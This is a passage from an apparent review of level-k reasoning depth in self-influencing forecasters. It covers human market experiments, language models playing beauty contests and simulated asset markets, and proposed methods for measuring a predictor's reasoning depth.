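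A lone forecaster can find the equilibrium by solving p = 60 + βp, without the process of elimination. The 53 lone forecasters had the reaction function in front of them, but only 12 gave the equilibrium, or a number very close to it, in the first round. Doubts about other people's reasoning can't explain the other 41 forecasts, since nobody else affected the price. These 53 people are the best human comparison for a single predictor that influences its own outcome.

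Most of the markets settled soon afterwards. Bao and Duffy counted a market as settled once its average forecast came within 3 of the equilibrium and stayed there.

| Feedback slope | Lone: average rounds to settle | Lone: settled within 5 rounds | Groups of three: average rounds to settle | Groups of three: settled within 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4.4 | 11 of 14 | 2.1 | 10 of 10 |
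| −0.9 | 8.2 | 8 of 12 | 7.1 | 9 of 10 |
| −2 | 8.8 | 8 of 13 | 17.3 | 3 of 11 |
| −4 | 5.5 | 12 of 14 | 40.9 | 0 of 10 |

All the lone forecasters settled, even with slopes of −2 and −4, where repeated steps move away from the equilibrium. They can't all have been forecasting the previous price, as ordinary retraining does, because with a slope of −2 that rule makes the price alternate between 0 and 60 forever. Only 2 of the lone forecasters and 7 of the 123 people in groups followed that rule.

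Forecasting the average of past prices works much better. Suppose the slope is −2 and someone first forecasts 30, which leads to a price of 0 (ignoring the shocks). Their next forecast is then 0, which leads to a price of 60. The average of those two prices is 30, and forecasting 30 leads to a price of 0 again. The average of all three prices is 20, and forecasting 20 leads to a price of 20, which is the equilibrium. The forecaster reached it without knowing anything about the reaction function or reasoning any steps ahead.

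Bao and Duffy simulated adaptive learning from each market's actual first forecast. On average, the simulations matched the later forecasts better than the equilibrium did in every condition that allowed the comparison. However, some lone forecasters' predictions alternated above and below the equilibrium, getting closer each time, as if the forecasters were working through one step of reasoning per round. Bao and Duffy classified 17 of the lone forecasters as adaptive learners, 12 as eductive learners and 24 as neither.

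Groups of three found it much harder to settle when the negative slope was steeper. With a slope of −4, six of the ten groups had not settled after 50 rounds, and the table counts each of them as taking 51. Bao and Duffy use a theoretical result that a group of N people can reason its way to the equilibrium only if the slope is between −N/(N − 2) and 1, or between −3 and 1 for three people. Evans and colleagues give a stricter lower limit of −N/(N − 1), or −1.5 for three people.

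Which of the two limits applies depends on whether forecasters allow for their own influence. Suppose that the slope is −2 and a member of a group of three expects the other two to raise their forecasts by 1 each. If she ignores her own influence, she expects the price to fall by 1.33 and lowers her forecast by that much. But her lower forecast would itself raise the price, and if she allows for this, she lowers her forecast by only 0.8. Successive adjustments therefore grow in the first case and shrink in the second. All 11 groups with this slope eventually settled, which fits the wider limit, though adaptive learning could also explain it.

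Bao and Duffy's design was unusually favourable to reasoning because participants knew the exact price equation and could calculate the equilibrium in advance. In most earlier learning-to-forecast experiments, participants didn't know the equation, so they couldn't do this. A trained predictor usually wouldn't know it either.

### Announcements that reveal the anchor

Once a market's price settles, it is hard to tell how deeply people reason, because someone who repeats the last price gives the same forecast as someone who solves the equation that sets the price. Evans and colleagues told these two kinds of forecaster apart by changing the equation partway through the experiment and announcing the change in advance.

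Their experiment placed 372 people in 62 markets of six, with slopes of 0.5, −0.9 and −2. Before starting, each participant had to calculate the price correctly from a given average forecast. A forecast earned up to 50 cents, and nothing if it was more than about 4 away from the price. The intercept γ started at 60. In 49 markets it rose to 90 in round 20, and in 26 of those it then fell to 45 in round 45. In the remaining 13 markets it rose to 90 only in the last round. A pop-up announced each change before participants made their forecasts.

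The old price was a natural anchor because everyone had just seen it. (In a settled market, it is also nearly the same as the last average forecast.) A level-0 participant repeats the old price, a level-1 participant puts it into the new equation, and each higher level puts in the forecast of the level below. When γ rises from 60 to 90 in a settled market, the levels give these forecasts:

| Feedback slope | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | New equilibrium |
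|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 | 150 | 165 | 172.5 | 180 |
| −0.9 | 31.6 | 61.6 | 34.6 | 58.9 | 47.4 |
| −2 | 20 | 50 | 0 | 90 | 30 |

Even level 1 does more than ordinary retraining could here, because a model retrained on the old prices would keep forecasting the old price until it had data from after the change.

Evans and colleagues took the average of the last two prices as the anchor, and assigned a forecast to a level if it was within 3 of that level's prediction. Combining all three slopes gives the following shares:

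| Classification | Round 1 | First announcement | Second announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 14.8% | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Level 1 | 7.3% | 24.1% | 14.1% |
| Level 2 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 3.8% |
| Level 3 | 3.2% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Near the equilibrium | 15.6% | 24.7% | 38% |
| None of these | 52.7% | 35.6% | 34.0% |

After each announcement, most of the people whom Evans and colleagues could classify had either taken one step or forecast something close to the equilibrium. Fewer than one in ten were at level 2 or 3. This differs from Nagel's guessing games, where two steps were common, and doesn't fit the view that most people stop after two or three steps. When the researchers assigned everyone in the markets with a slope of 0.5 to the nearest category, 57% were at level 1 after the first announcement, 25% were at level 0 and only 12% were near the equilibrium.

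The categories are less clear-cut than they appear in the table. Only about 40% of the forecasts near the equilibrium matched it exactly, and some of the rest may have come from people who took four or more steps. With a slope of −0.9, level 1 is hard to tell from level 3, and level 0 from level 2. About a third of forecasts fitted no category. When Evans and colleagues used a stricter or looser margin than 3, the share of forecasts they could classify after an announcement ranged from about 50% to about 70%.

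The first round is much weaker evidence because participants had no past prices to start from. For the markets with a slope of 0.5, Evans and colleagues used the most common first-round forecast as the anchor, so some forecasts were bound to match it. In the 2022 working paper, Evans and colleagues concluded that the round gave no strong evidence of level-k reasoning, and that many participants seemed to pick whole numbers without much strategic thought.

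Response times offer some independent support for the classification. In announcement rounds, people at level 3 spent roughly 20 seconds longer on their forecasts than people at level 0, after adjusting for differences between individuals and for people's general tendency to get faster over time.

### Forecasts on both sides of the equilibrium

Some economists have doubted level-k theory's prediction that people's forecasts will alternate around the equilibrium under negative feedback. Evans and colleagues quote George-Marios Angeletos and Karthik Sastry, who knew of no experiment that showed this pattern and suspected it was a "bug" in the theory.

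The markets with a slope of −2 are the best test because forecasts at different levels of reasoning are so far apart there. After an announcement, forecasts bunched around the values that the theory predicted, on both sides of the equilibrium. Evans and colleagues also found individual participants whose forecasts alternated between the two sides over time.

This is good evidence that some people overshoot the equilibrium because they reason in steps, but less useful for measuring how many steps they take. Since prices can't be negative, levels 2, 4 and 6 all forecast 0 after the first announcement, and levels 3, 5 and 7 all forecast 90. A confused participant might also have chosen 0 because it was the lowest number allowed, or 90 because it appeared in the announcement. A forecast of 50 is harder to explain without a step of reasoning.

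The markets with a slope of −2 were also the least stable. Between rounds 2 and 19, the price was within 3 of the equilibrium in 56% of rounds, compared with 82% when the slope was 0.5 and 92% when it was −0.9. After the first announcement, the −2 markets' figure rose to 67%, still the lowest of the three. By contrast, all of Bao and Duffy's groups of three settled with a slope of −2. Group size may explain part of the difference, since the wider theoretical limit is −1.5 for six people and −3 for three. Evans and colleagues also used a stricter test, because they measured the price, which moves by 2 for each unit of error in the average forecast.

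### Why deep reasoning can lose money

A participant who solves the new equation correctly can still make a large error if others don't. Suppose γ rises to 90 in a market with a slope of 0.5. The participants are divided among the levels in the proportions that Evans and colleagues found for this slope, and each makes exactly the forecast for their level. Their average forecast is then about 147, and the price is about 163.5. Someone who forecast the equilibrium of 180 misses by about 16.5 and earns nothing. The level-2 forecast of 165 would have been the best, so this person would do better next time by reasoning less deeply.

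Evans and colleagues found signs of such revisions in the round after the first announcement. People who changed level had usually made larger errors than people who didn't. With a slope of 0.5, the average error was 29 for those who changed and 12 for those who didn't. The averages were 18 and 8 with a slope of −0.9, and 23 and 15 with a slope of −2. Between 31% and 49% of participants kept the same level, depending on the slope.

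When the slope was 0.5, 55% of those who changed level moved to the one that would have been best in the previous round, and 40% did so when the slope was −0.9. Someone switching at random among the other four categories would pick that level about a quarter of the time. With a slope of −2, the figure was 35% after the first announcement and 24% after the second, neither clearly different from chance. These percentages count moves both up and down, although Evans and colleagues report in the working paper that the best level was often lower than the one a person had just used.

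Shallow reasoning can therefore persist even among people who learn from their mistakes. As a market settles, all levels of reasoning give nearly the same forecast, so shallow reasoners lose little and have no reason to change. When the equation next changes, the shallow reasoners' forecasts keep the price from moving as far as the deepest reasoners expect, and the deepest reasoners make large errors. Some of them then reason less deeply, which helps keep the average depth low.

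Over the course of the experiment, however, people came to reason more deeply when the slope was 0.5 or −0.9. When it was −2, repeating the old price and choosing the equilibrium both became more common. The experiment included at most two announcements, so it can't show whether shallow reasoning would have persisted after many more.

Evans and colleagues built a model in which the anchor follows past prices and some people switch each round to the depth that would have worked best in the previous one. They also prove when such a market settles. With a slope of −0.9, the model's average squared error in predicting prices was 6.0, compared with 12.4 if depth stayed fixed, 9.8 if the anchor stayed fixed and 13.2 if everyone always forecast the equilibrium. Both kinds of adjustment therefore seem to matter. With a slope of −2, the model's predictions were not statistically significantly better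 than those made by assuming everyone forecasts the equilibrium.

A lone predictor wouldn't face the same pressure to reason less deeply. The participant who forecast 180 was wrong only because five other people helped set the price. If a lone predictor had announced 180, the price would have been 180. With any slope between −1 and 1, its errors would never give it a reason to take fewer steps. Several predictors whose forecasts jointly affect the outcome, such as competing navigation services, could face the same problem as the participants.

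The other half of the explanation does apply to a lone predictor. Once its forecasts have settled at the equilibrium, every depth of reasoning gives the same answer, so further training on those outcomes can't reward deeper reasoning. A difference in depth would appear only if the equilibrium moved.

### Forecasting two linked quantities

Anufriev, Duffy and Panchenko (2019), in *Planar Beauty Contests*, extended this work to two quantities. Groups of ten people guessed two numbers, a and b, in each of 15 rounds, and earned more the closer their guesses were to two targets. The target for a depended on the average guess for a, and the target for b depended on both averages. Participants knew the equations, and the equilibrium was always a = 90 and b = 20. The researchers changed only how strongly the guesses affected the targets.

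Each number had its own feedback slope, the amount its target moved when the average guess for that number rose by one. The groups learned the equilibrium when both slopes were between −1 and 1, or when one was below −1 and the other was between 0 and 1. They failed when one slope was above 1, or when both were outside −1 to 1. In those cases, their guesses moved to the edge of the permitted range.

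People's success when one slope was below −1 is surprising, because if everyone reasoned at the same depth, each step should have taken them further from the equilibrium. Anufriev and colleagues could explain the result either with a form of adaptive learning or with a mixture of people reasoning at different depths.

The earlier crop-price example shows why a mixture of depths helps. With a slope of −1.5 and an equilibrium of 40, the forecasts at depths 0, 1 and 2 were 44, 34 and 49. Their average, about 42.3, is closer to the equilibrium than any of the three. When the slope is above 1, the forecasts at every depth lie on the same side of the equilibrium, so averaging can't cancel the errors. A lone predictor could get a similar benefit by averaging its past outcomes, as Bao and Duffy's adaptive learners did.

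The evidence comes from only 16 sessions across the four systems, according to the supplement to the published version, *Learning in Two-Dimensional Beauty Contest Games* (2021). The task was also made easier because the target for *a* never depended on *b*. A participant could work out *a* first and then use it to find *b*, whereas forecasts for two neighbouring roads would usually affect each other.

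## What tests on trained models show

Most tests of reasoning depth in trained models have language models play guessing games or forecast prices in simulated markets, using setups that economists designed for people. One study instead tests a small network trained on rock-paper-scissors, and another examines people who played against language models. None of the evidence comes from predictors in real feedback loops.

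### Guesses in the beauty contest

Early chatbots played the beauty contest poorly. Barak and Costa-Gomes tested ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) and Claude 2 in February 2024 for their paper *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025). In a three-player version with a multiplier of ⅔, both chatbots guessed 50, which takes no steps of reasoning.

A program that calls the model several times can add the missing reasoning steps. In *K-Level Reasoning*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 predict what each opponent would do at a lower level of reasoning, then gave it those predictions before it chose. With three levels of this prompting, its measured depth rose from 0.25 to 1.89, about the same depth as readers of financial newspapers. The surrounding program set the number of steps, much as the simulation loop did in DynaMIT.

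Later models took more reasoning steps without this help. In *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), Kader and Lee tested models on several guessing games and found that those trained for reasoning took about three steps, while people took fewer than two.

A model's guess and its explanation for that guess can imply different depths of reasoning. In *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames*, Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) ran 25 two-player guessing contests with each of four models. They converted each model's average guess into a depth, with 50 as the starting point, and had the model count the nested beliefs in its own explanation.

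| Model | Average guess | Depth implied by the guess | Steps in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.7 | 1.28 | 2.17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.9 | 1.92 | 2.17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3 | 2.92 | 2.57 |
| GPT-4o | 11.2 | 3.69 | 2.27 |

The implied depths differ almost threefold, but the explanations contain about the same number of steps. The two-player format may explain this, because the lower number always wins, so a low guess may reflect that insight rather than a long chain of reasoning. But none of the models ever chose zero, the guess that cannot lose, while about 10% of the students and 36% of the professionals in the original human experiment did.

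### Whether a model's level is fixed

Teo (2026) argues in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that a language model's level of reasoning rises with its size but does not change during a game. The study, a working draft from June 2026, used six versions of Qwen 2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each played a one-shot beauty contest at several settings, with 30 simulated players per setting.

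The evidence that reasoning depth increases with model size is weak. Larger models guessed lower at three of the five sampling temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is), but only if one leaves out the models with 3 billion and 32 billion parameters. Four models would fall into this order by chance one time in 24.

The two exceptions also show that a guess can easily give the wrong idea of how many steps a model reasoned. The 3-billion model averaged about 0.9 when Teo compressed its weights to four bits, and 44.5 at eight bits. Counting from 50, those averages would mean ten steps of reasoning and less than one, though only the compression had changed. The 32-billion model guessed 44.44 at every temperature, which is about a third of a step from 50. But 44.44 is also two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so the model may have eliminated impossible guesses from the top of the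 range and stopped after two rounds.

Teo's evidence that models don't adapt comes from a different game, in which four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds. Every token a player puts into a shared pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' rose slightly on average at every size. Even when the instructions identified the last round, the 32-billion-parameter model kept contributing at all but one temperature. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a response suited to the type of game rather than work one out from the game's current state.

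This is weak evidence about depth of reasoning, since a player in this game earns most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. Steady contributions could just reflect a trained tendency to cooperate, and Teo found that instruction-tuned models started with higher contributions than untuned ones. Teo also cites a test of 25 models, many of them more capable, in which models stopped cooperating in the last round. In a repeated beauty contest, Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi found that larger models were better at playing strategically across rounds and tracking opponents' moves. Their workshop paper appears in *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026).

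The strongest evidence against a fixed level of reasoning comes from changing the opponents. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) had 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the beauty contest against humans, other AI models, and "AI models like you". Each model played each version 50 times, for a total of 4,200 guesses.

Three of the older or smaller models behaved as Teo describes. Whoever the opponents were, the median guess was 50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 33 for Claude 3 Haiku and 22 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are the guesses of levels 0, 1 and 2. But 21 of the 28 models guessed lower against AI models than against humans. Across those 21, the typical median was 20 against humans, a little over two steps from 50, and zero against other AI models.

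A guess of 20 against humans therefore didn't mark the limit of what these models could do. It was also sensible, since it would be exactly right if people averaged 30. However, Kim's prompts named the game, whose equilibrium of zero is famous, so a model could have recalled the answer without working through any steps of reasoning. GPT-4.1 nano's median guess was zero even against humans.

### What people expect of a language model

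People also adjust their guesses when they face a language model. Barak and Costa-Gomes had 72 university students play the three-player contest for money, first against other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models, and the share of students who chose zero rose from 4% to 15%. Of the 11 who chose zero against the models, six said the models could reason their way to zero, and four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone would share the prize.

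Both models had guessed 50, so any lower number beat them, and overestimating the models' depth did not hurt the students' results. Part of the change may also have come from practice, because everyone played against people first. When the researchers excluded the session in which students had the least practice before the human game, the difference shrank to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

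For a public predictor, such expectations are part of the reaction function. Readers who assume a forecast already accounts for their response may react differently from readers who take it as a plain extrapolation.

### Games in which each choice reveals one depth

In many games, players at different depths make the same choice. If two people are dividing a pile of goods, for example, the best reply to any demand may be to claim whatever is left. A player at depth 2 then makes the same demand as a player at depth 0. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, August 2026) presents four games that avoid this overlap. The study covered depths from 1 to 10 and tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

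In one game, each of two players picks a whole number from 50 to 70 and receives that many points. A player whose number is exactly 2 below the opponent's gets 24 more, and one whose number is 1 below gets 8 more. A player who ignores the opponent (depth 0) picks 70. The best reply to 70 is 68 (depth 1), the best reply to 68 is 66 (depth 2), and so on down to 50 at depth 10.

A model could produce this sequence by subtracting 2 repeatedly, without thinking about the opponent at all. The "Ring 11–20" game prevents that. Five players sit in a ring and pick numbers from 1 to 20. Each receives the number picked, plus 10 for being exactly 3 below the left neighbour or 3 for being exactly 7 above the right neighbour. The choices at successive depths are

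20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13.

The sequence jumps from 11 to 18 because undercutting 11 would earn only 8 + 10 = 18 points, whereas choosing 18 earns 18 + 3 = 21. A model that only extended the pattern in the first few numbers would answer 8.

In one condition, the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, and the correct choice required reasoning one level deeper. Each model played each game 20 times at each depth. The ring game scores leave out depth 10, where the sequence returns to 20. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct choices.

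| Model | 50–70 game | Auction | Demand game | Ring game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49 | 54 | 49 | 41 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91 | 93 | 84 | 86 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89 | 88 | 88 | 71 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90 | 91 | 87 | 87 |

These models can take far more than two or three reasoning steps when a prompt tells them how many. The high scores in the ring game are hard to explain by simple extrapolation, or by recall, since the game was new.

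Zhang and Sarkar also found that the depth of each model's written reasoning almost always matched the depth of its choice. To measure the written depth, they used another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to extract from the reasoning the choice each tested model predicted for its opponent. At depths beyond 4, Sonnet scored lower because it stopped one step short, though the steps it wrote down were correct. Its choices were within one level of the right answer in at least 91% of trials in every game.

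The wording of the prompts changed at the same point. Up to depth 4, the prompts described the opponent's thinking in ordinary language, and beyond that gave a level number. Sonnet may have played at the stated level instead of replying to it, which would also leave it one step short. The experiment can't separate this explanation from a real limit on depth.

In the other condition, the prompt did not describe the opponent, but the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past choices. This is closer to the situation of a predictor that has to learn a reaction from records. When those choices followed the opponent's level fairly closely, the models scored 81% to 91% in the 50–70 game, 55% to 66% in the ring game, 10% to 18% in the auction, and below 3% in the demand game.

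The scoring may exaggerate this failure. In the auction, both players bid from 0 to 10 and pay what they bid, and the higher bidder wins 12. Under the study's formula, a simulated level-4 opponent bids 4 about 63% of the time and more than 4 in most other cases. The study counts only a bid of 5 as correct, but a bid of 6 would earn more on average, about 4.9 against 4.0, because it also beats most of the bids above 4. The models were within one level of the answer scored as correct in 78% to 90% of auction trials, so many of the answers scored as errors may have been good replies to an unpredictable opponent.

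The same problem affects the deepest case in the 50–70 game. The models chose 70 in 64 of 80 trials, but the study counted only 50 as correct. Against opponents whose choices vary this much, 70 earns slightly more than 50 on average. Researchers can infer a player's depth of reasoning from its choice only if they know what it expects its opponents to do, including how randomly it expects them to choose.

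Even the clean results measure whether a model can carry out a given number of reasoning steps, not how many it would take when asked only for an accurate forecast.

### Language models in forecasting markets

The learning-to-forecast markets described earlier put language models in a simulated feedback loop. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) placed six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in each market for 50 rounds. The equilibrium price was 60, and the feedback slope was 20/21 or −20/21 (about ±0.95). The prompts explained which kind of feedback applied. Before each forecast, a model could see all past prices and its own past forecasts.

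Under negative feedback, groups of people usually reached the equilibrium within ten rounds. GPT-4 took 10 to 15 rounds and GPT-3.5 about 25. Under positive feedback, GPT-4 soon settled slightly above 60, while GPT-3.5 produced long swings in price, as some groups of people did.

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues classify the models as naive forecasters under negative feedback, meaning that they repeat the last price (depth 1). But this can't be the whole explanation, because with a slope of −0.95 the distance to the equilibrium would shrink by only 5% a round, and about half of it would remain after 15 rounds. GPT-4 converged faster than that. The classification leaves out the early rounds, when differences in depth would be easiest to see. GPT-4 may have averaged past prices early on, or taken more than one step at a time.

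Convergence depended on memory length, meaning how many of its own earlier replies, including the reasoning, the model could see. GPT-4 converged under both kinds of feedback with a memory of three or five rounds, but under neither with a memory of one. The full price history was available in every case, so the difference came from the model's record of its own thinking. The longer record may have helped it notice that its approach kept failing, but the experiment doesn't show why it mattered.

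The written reasoning did not always match the forecasts. At the peak of one price swing, a GPT-3.5 agent wrote that it expected the price to rise further, but then gave a forecast 2.5 lower than its previous one, which helped end the rise. The close match Zhang and Sarkar found between stated and acted depth may therefore not hold for other models or tasks.

In *Machine Spirits* (2026), Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues tested 15 models in an asset market in April 2026. Each round's price was the sum of the average forecast of the next price and an expected dividend of 3, divided by 1.05 to allow for 5% interest. The models knew the dividend and the interest rate but not the price equation, and they could see all past prices and their own last two replies. The steady equilibrium was again 60, and forecasts could not exceed 1,000.

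When all six agents were copies of the same model, the results fell into three groups:

- **Close to the equilibrium.** GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at or very near 60. Gemini 3 Flash forecast exactly 60 every time.
- **Large bubbles.** o3-mini, o3, OLMo 3 7B Think and Qwen3-14B always produced bubbles, in which the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds. Qwen3-32B did so in 40% of its runs. Five of the six human groups in the original experiment had also produced bubbles.
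- **Neither.** The other seven models produced no bubbles, but most of their agents made systematic forecasting errors.

Limited depth can't explain the bubbles. If forecasters start at 100 and apply the price equation repeatedly, they get 98.1, then 96.3, and so on down towards 60. For a bubble to grow, they have to expect the price to keep rising, which means following a trend rather than reasoning a certain number of steps. Such a forecast can even come true. If everyone expects the gap between the price and 60 to grow by 5% a round, it does, until the price nears the limit. Only one of o3's six bubbles provably grew faster than this.

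More reasoning did not always bring the price closer to equilibrium. Qwen3-14B produced bubbles with its reasoning mode on and none with it off. Saxena and colleagues suggest that models of middling ability are capable enough to extrapolate a trend aggressively but not to work out the equilibrium. A forecast of 60 does not prove deep reasoning either, because dividing the dividend by the interest rate (3/0.05) is a textbook way to value such an asset.

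The models also responded to one another. Only two of the six models produced bubbles in markets made up of their own copies, but when all six shared a market, about half of the 50 runs produced bubbles. In another test, either Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini joined five copies of Qwen3-14B. Each began by forecasting 60 and switched to following the trend when that failed.

Gemini's explanations described what the other participants were likely to forecast, and it earned an average of 536 points a round out of a possible 1,300. GPT-5 Mini blended the equilibrium with the trend for a while, and earned 320. Gemini's approach sharpened the price swings, while GPT-5 Mini's dampened them. The models clearly changed how they forecast during the game, contrary to Teo's account, and Gemini profited from predicting others while making the market less stable.

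### Looking inside a network

A network's internal activity may reveal reasoning that its answers do not. In *LSTM model predicting outcome of strategic thinking task*, Stepanik (2023) trained a small recurrent network, an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time. The data came from 100 people playing rock-paper-scissors against computer opponents at levels 0, 1 and 2. The network learned to predict the computer's next move with 92% accuracy, excluding random moves.

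Stepanik then trained a second network to identify the computer's level from the first network's internal activity. After a few rounds of a game, it was right in more than 99% of test cases. When Stepanik joined two games in which the computer played at different levels, the second network soon detected the change.

The first network had therefore formed a representation of its opponent's level, though nothing in its training referred to levels. This doesn't show how many steps the network itself took. It also doesn't prove that the network used the information to make its predictions, which a researcher could test by altering the relevant activity and checking whether the predicted move changed accordingly.

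Researchers could use a similar method to look for the intermediate steps of a forecast. In the lending example, a predictor that outputs 10.6% after a past score of 20% might have calculated 14% and then 11.6% on the way. If those values appeared in that order in its internal activity, and altering one changed the final output as the reaction function implies, this would be good evidence that the predictor reasoned in three steps.

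### Models facing copies or records of themselves

A direct test would give a predictor its own last published forecast, tell it how the outcome responds to forecasts, and infer its depth of reasoning from its next forecast. No published experiment seems to have done this, but several come close.

Kim varied whether the opponents were other AI models or models "like you". Of the 21 models that guessed lower against AI than against humans, 20 had a slightly lower average guess when the opponents were like themselves, though 13 had the same median guess against both kinds of AI opponent. Kim interprets the general pattern as self-awareness, but a model could meet Kim's criterion just by treating AI opponents as more rational than humans.

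The beauty contest is also a poor test of how a model reasons about exact copies of itself. If every copy gives the same answer, they all tie whether they choose 0 or 20, so none gains by reasoning further. A lone forecaster can gain by reasoning further when the outcome will be two-thirds of whatever it forecasts, because only a forecast of zero comes true.

Telling a model that it faces itself can change its behaviour in other ways. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), a study of repeated public goods games, told models either that they were playing "another AI agent" or that they were playing themselves. Contributions changed for five or six of the nine combinations of prompts in its two-player studies, though the difference was never more than 4 points in the first of these studies. The games measure willingness to cooperate with a copy, not depth of reasoning.

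The market experiments with six copies of one model come closest to putting a predictor in a feedback loop. The average forecast was in effect the model's own, and the model saw its earlier forecasts and the resulting prices. But the researchers didn't tell the agents that the others were copies, and didn't estimate how many steps of reasoning the agents took. Such an estimate would have been nearly impossible in the stable markets because prices settled.

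Models may have no special insight into their past selves. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how they would behave in various tests. When they were given a record of their past behaviour, their predictions had a correlation of only 0.19 with what they did. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records, did better, at 0.28. The models also predicted their own behaviour no better from their own records than from another model's. This suggests that a predictor may have to study its past self as it would any other forecaster. That would be enough when the last forecast is on record, but it would make an unrecorded anchor harder to guess.

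### How to measure a predictor's depth

A researcher who controls the outcome can set a known reaction function and a known anchor. With a straight-line reaction, an anchor a and a self-consistent forecast p*, the depth implied by a forecast p is

k = ln(|p − p*| / |a − p*|) / ln|β|.

One slope is not enough to identify a predictor's depth of reasoning, because other rules can produce the same slope. The table shows forecasts for an anchor of 80 and a self-consistent value of 40. The fourth row shows a predictor that doesn't reason in steps and always moves three-quarters of the way to 40.

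| Rule | β = 0.5 | β = −0.5 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 1 | 60 | 20 | 72 |
| Depth 2 | 50 | 50 | 65.6 |
| Depth 3 | 45 | 35 | 60.5 |
| Three-quarters of the way | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Solves for the equilibrium | 40 | 40 | 40 |

With slopes of 0.5 and −0.5, the three-quarters rule gives the same forecasts as depth-2 reasoning. With a slope of 0.8, its forecast would imply a depth of about 6. A predictor that takes two steps should give all three forecasts in the depth-2 row. Negative slopes are useful because forecasts from odd and even depths fall on opposite sides of the equilibrium. A slope of exactly −1 cannot identify the number of steps, because the forecasts keep alternating between the same two values as depth increases.

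The researcher also has to check that the predictor starts from the intended anchor. With a slope of 0.5, a predictor that answers 42.5 could have taken four steps from the published forecast of 80, or two steps from 50, the midpoint of a scale from 0 to 100. If the researcher changes the published forecast to 8, the first predictor's answer moves to 38 and the second's stays at 42.5. A predictor that has solved for the equilibrium would answer 40 both times.

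The anchor should be well away from the equilibrium, and the prompt should not give away the first step. If the prompt includes the fact that 80 led to an outcome of 60, a predictor can reach depth 1 by repeating 60. The announcements in the experiment by Evans and colleagues solved both problems by changing the price equation after the market had settled. Rounding can also hide the difference between depths. With a slope of 0.5, the depth-5 and depth-6 forecasts are 41.3 and 40.6, which both round to 41, while with a slope of 0.9 they are more than 2 points apart.

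The test should not resemble a well-known game, because a model may recall the answer instead of computing it. Zhang and Sarkar cite studies in which models did much worse on randomly generated games than on famous ones, or kept giving the famous game's answer after changed payoffs made it wrong. A straight-line reaction has another weakness, because a predictor can solve it with algebra or extend the pattern of the first few steps.

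A researcher could instead give the predictor a table of outcomes for every possible forecast, with irregular jumps like those in the ring game. If a forecast of 80 leads to 30, 30 leads to 65 and 65 leads to 20, an answer of 65 suggests that the predictor took two steps from 80. That answer could not have come from memory or from extrapolating a simple pattern.

The test should also separate what a predictor can do from what it does by default. In one version, researchers would ask the predictor for a stated number of steps, as Zhang and Sarkar did, and in another they would ask only for an accurate forecast. In a third, they could tell it that nobody will see the answer, to check whether publication makes a difference. The random variation in the outcome should be the same size whatever the forecast, as in the human price experiments, so that the predictor can't improve its score by steering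 the outcome.

Such prompts would measure how a language model reasons about a reaction described to it. A predictor that learns from deployment needs a longer test. The researcher could train successive versions on simulated outcomes, with different slopes and anchors, and then present a combination that was not used in training. If the new version repeats the last outcome as its forecast, it has learned depth-1 reasoning. If it goes beyond that, changing only the recorded forecast would show how many steps of reasoning it uses.

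In a real feedback loop, the researcher would also have to estimate the slope, and an error in that estimate would distort the measured depth. For example, if the true slope is 0.5 and the self-consistent value is 40, a predictor that starts at 80 reaches 50 in two steps. A researcher who knows the self-consistent value but thinks the slope is 0.7 would calculate a depth of almost 4 instead of 2.

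## Stability when a predictor of limited depth is retrained

A predictor in use publishes repeated forecasts, and each new version starts from those of earlier versions. An error that does little harm in one round may shrink, repeat or grow over many rounds. Nearly all the evidence here comes from mathematics and simulations, some of which model people who forecast prices or alter their data to suit a platform. None of it comes from language models playing games or from predictors in real feedback loops.

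### Many rounds at the same depth

If a predictor takes k steps from its last published forecast each round, and the reaction function stays the same, it will publish every k-th forecast in the series that ordinary retraining would produce. In the lending example, a depth-1 lender that starts from a score of 20% takes three years to reach 10.6% and six to reach 10.04%. A depth-3 lender with the same starting score announces 10.6% in the first year and 10.04% in the second.

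With a straight-line reaction, each round of retraining a depth-k predictor multiplies its distance from the self-consistent forecast by βᵏ, as the single-round formula implies. Greater depth therefore makes retraining converge or diverge faster. If β is 0.9 and the first forecast is 40 points off, a depth-3 predictor comes within one point after 12 rounds, while a depth-1 predictor takes 36. If β is 1.1, the distance grows by 10% a round at depth 1 and by 33% at depth 3.

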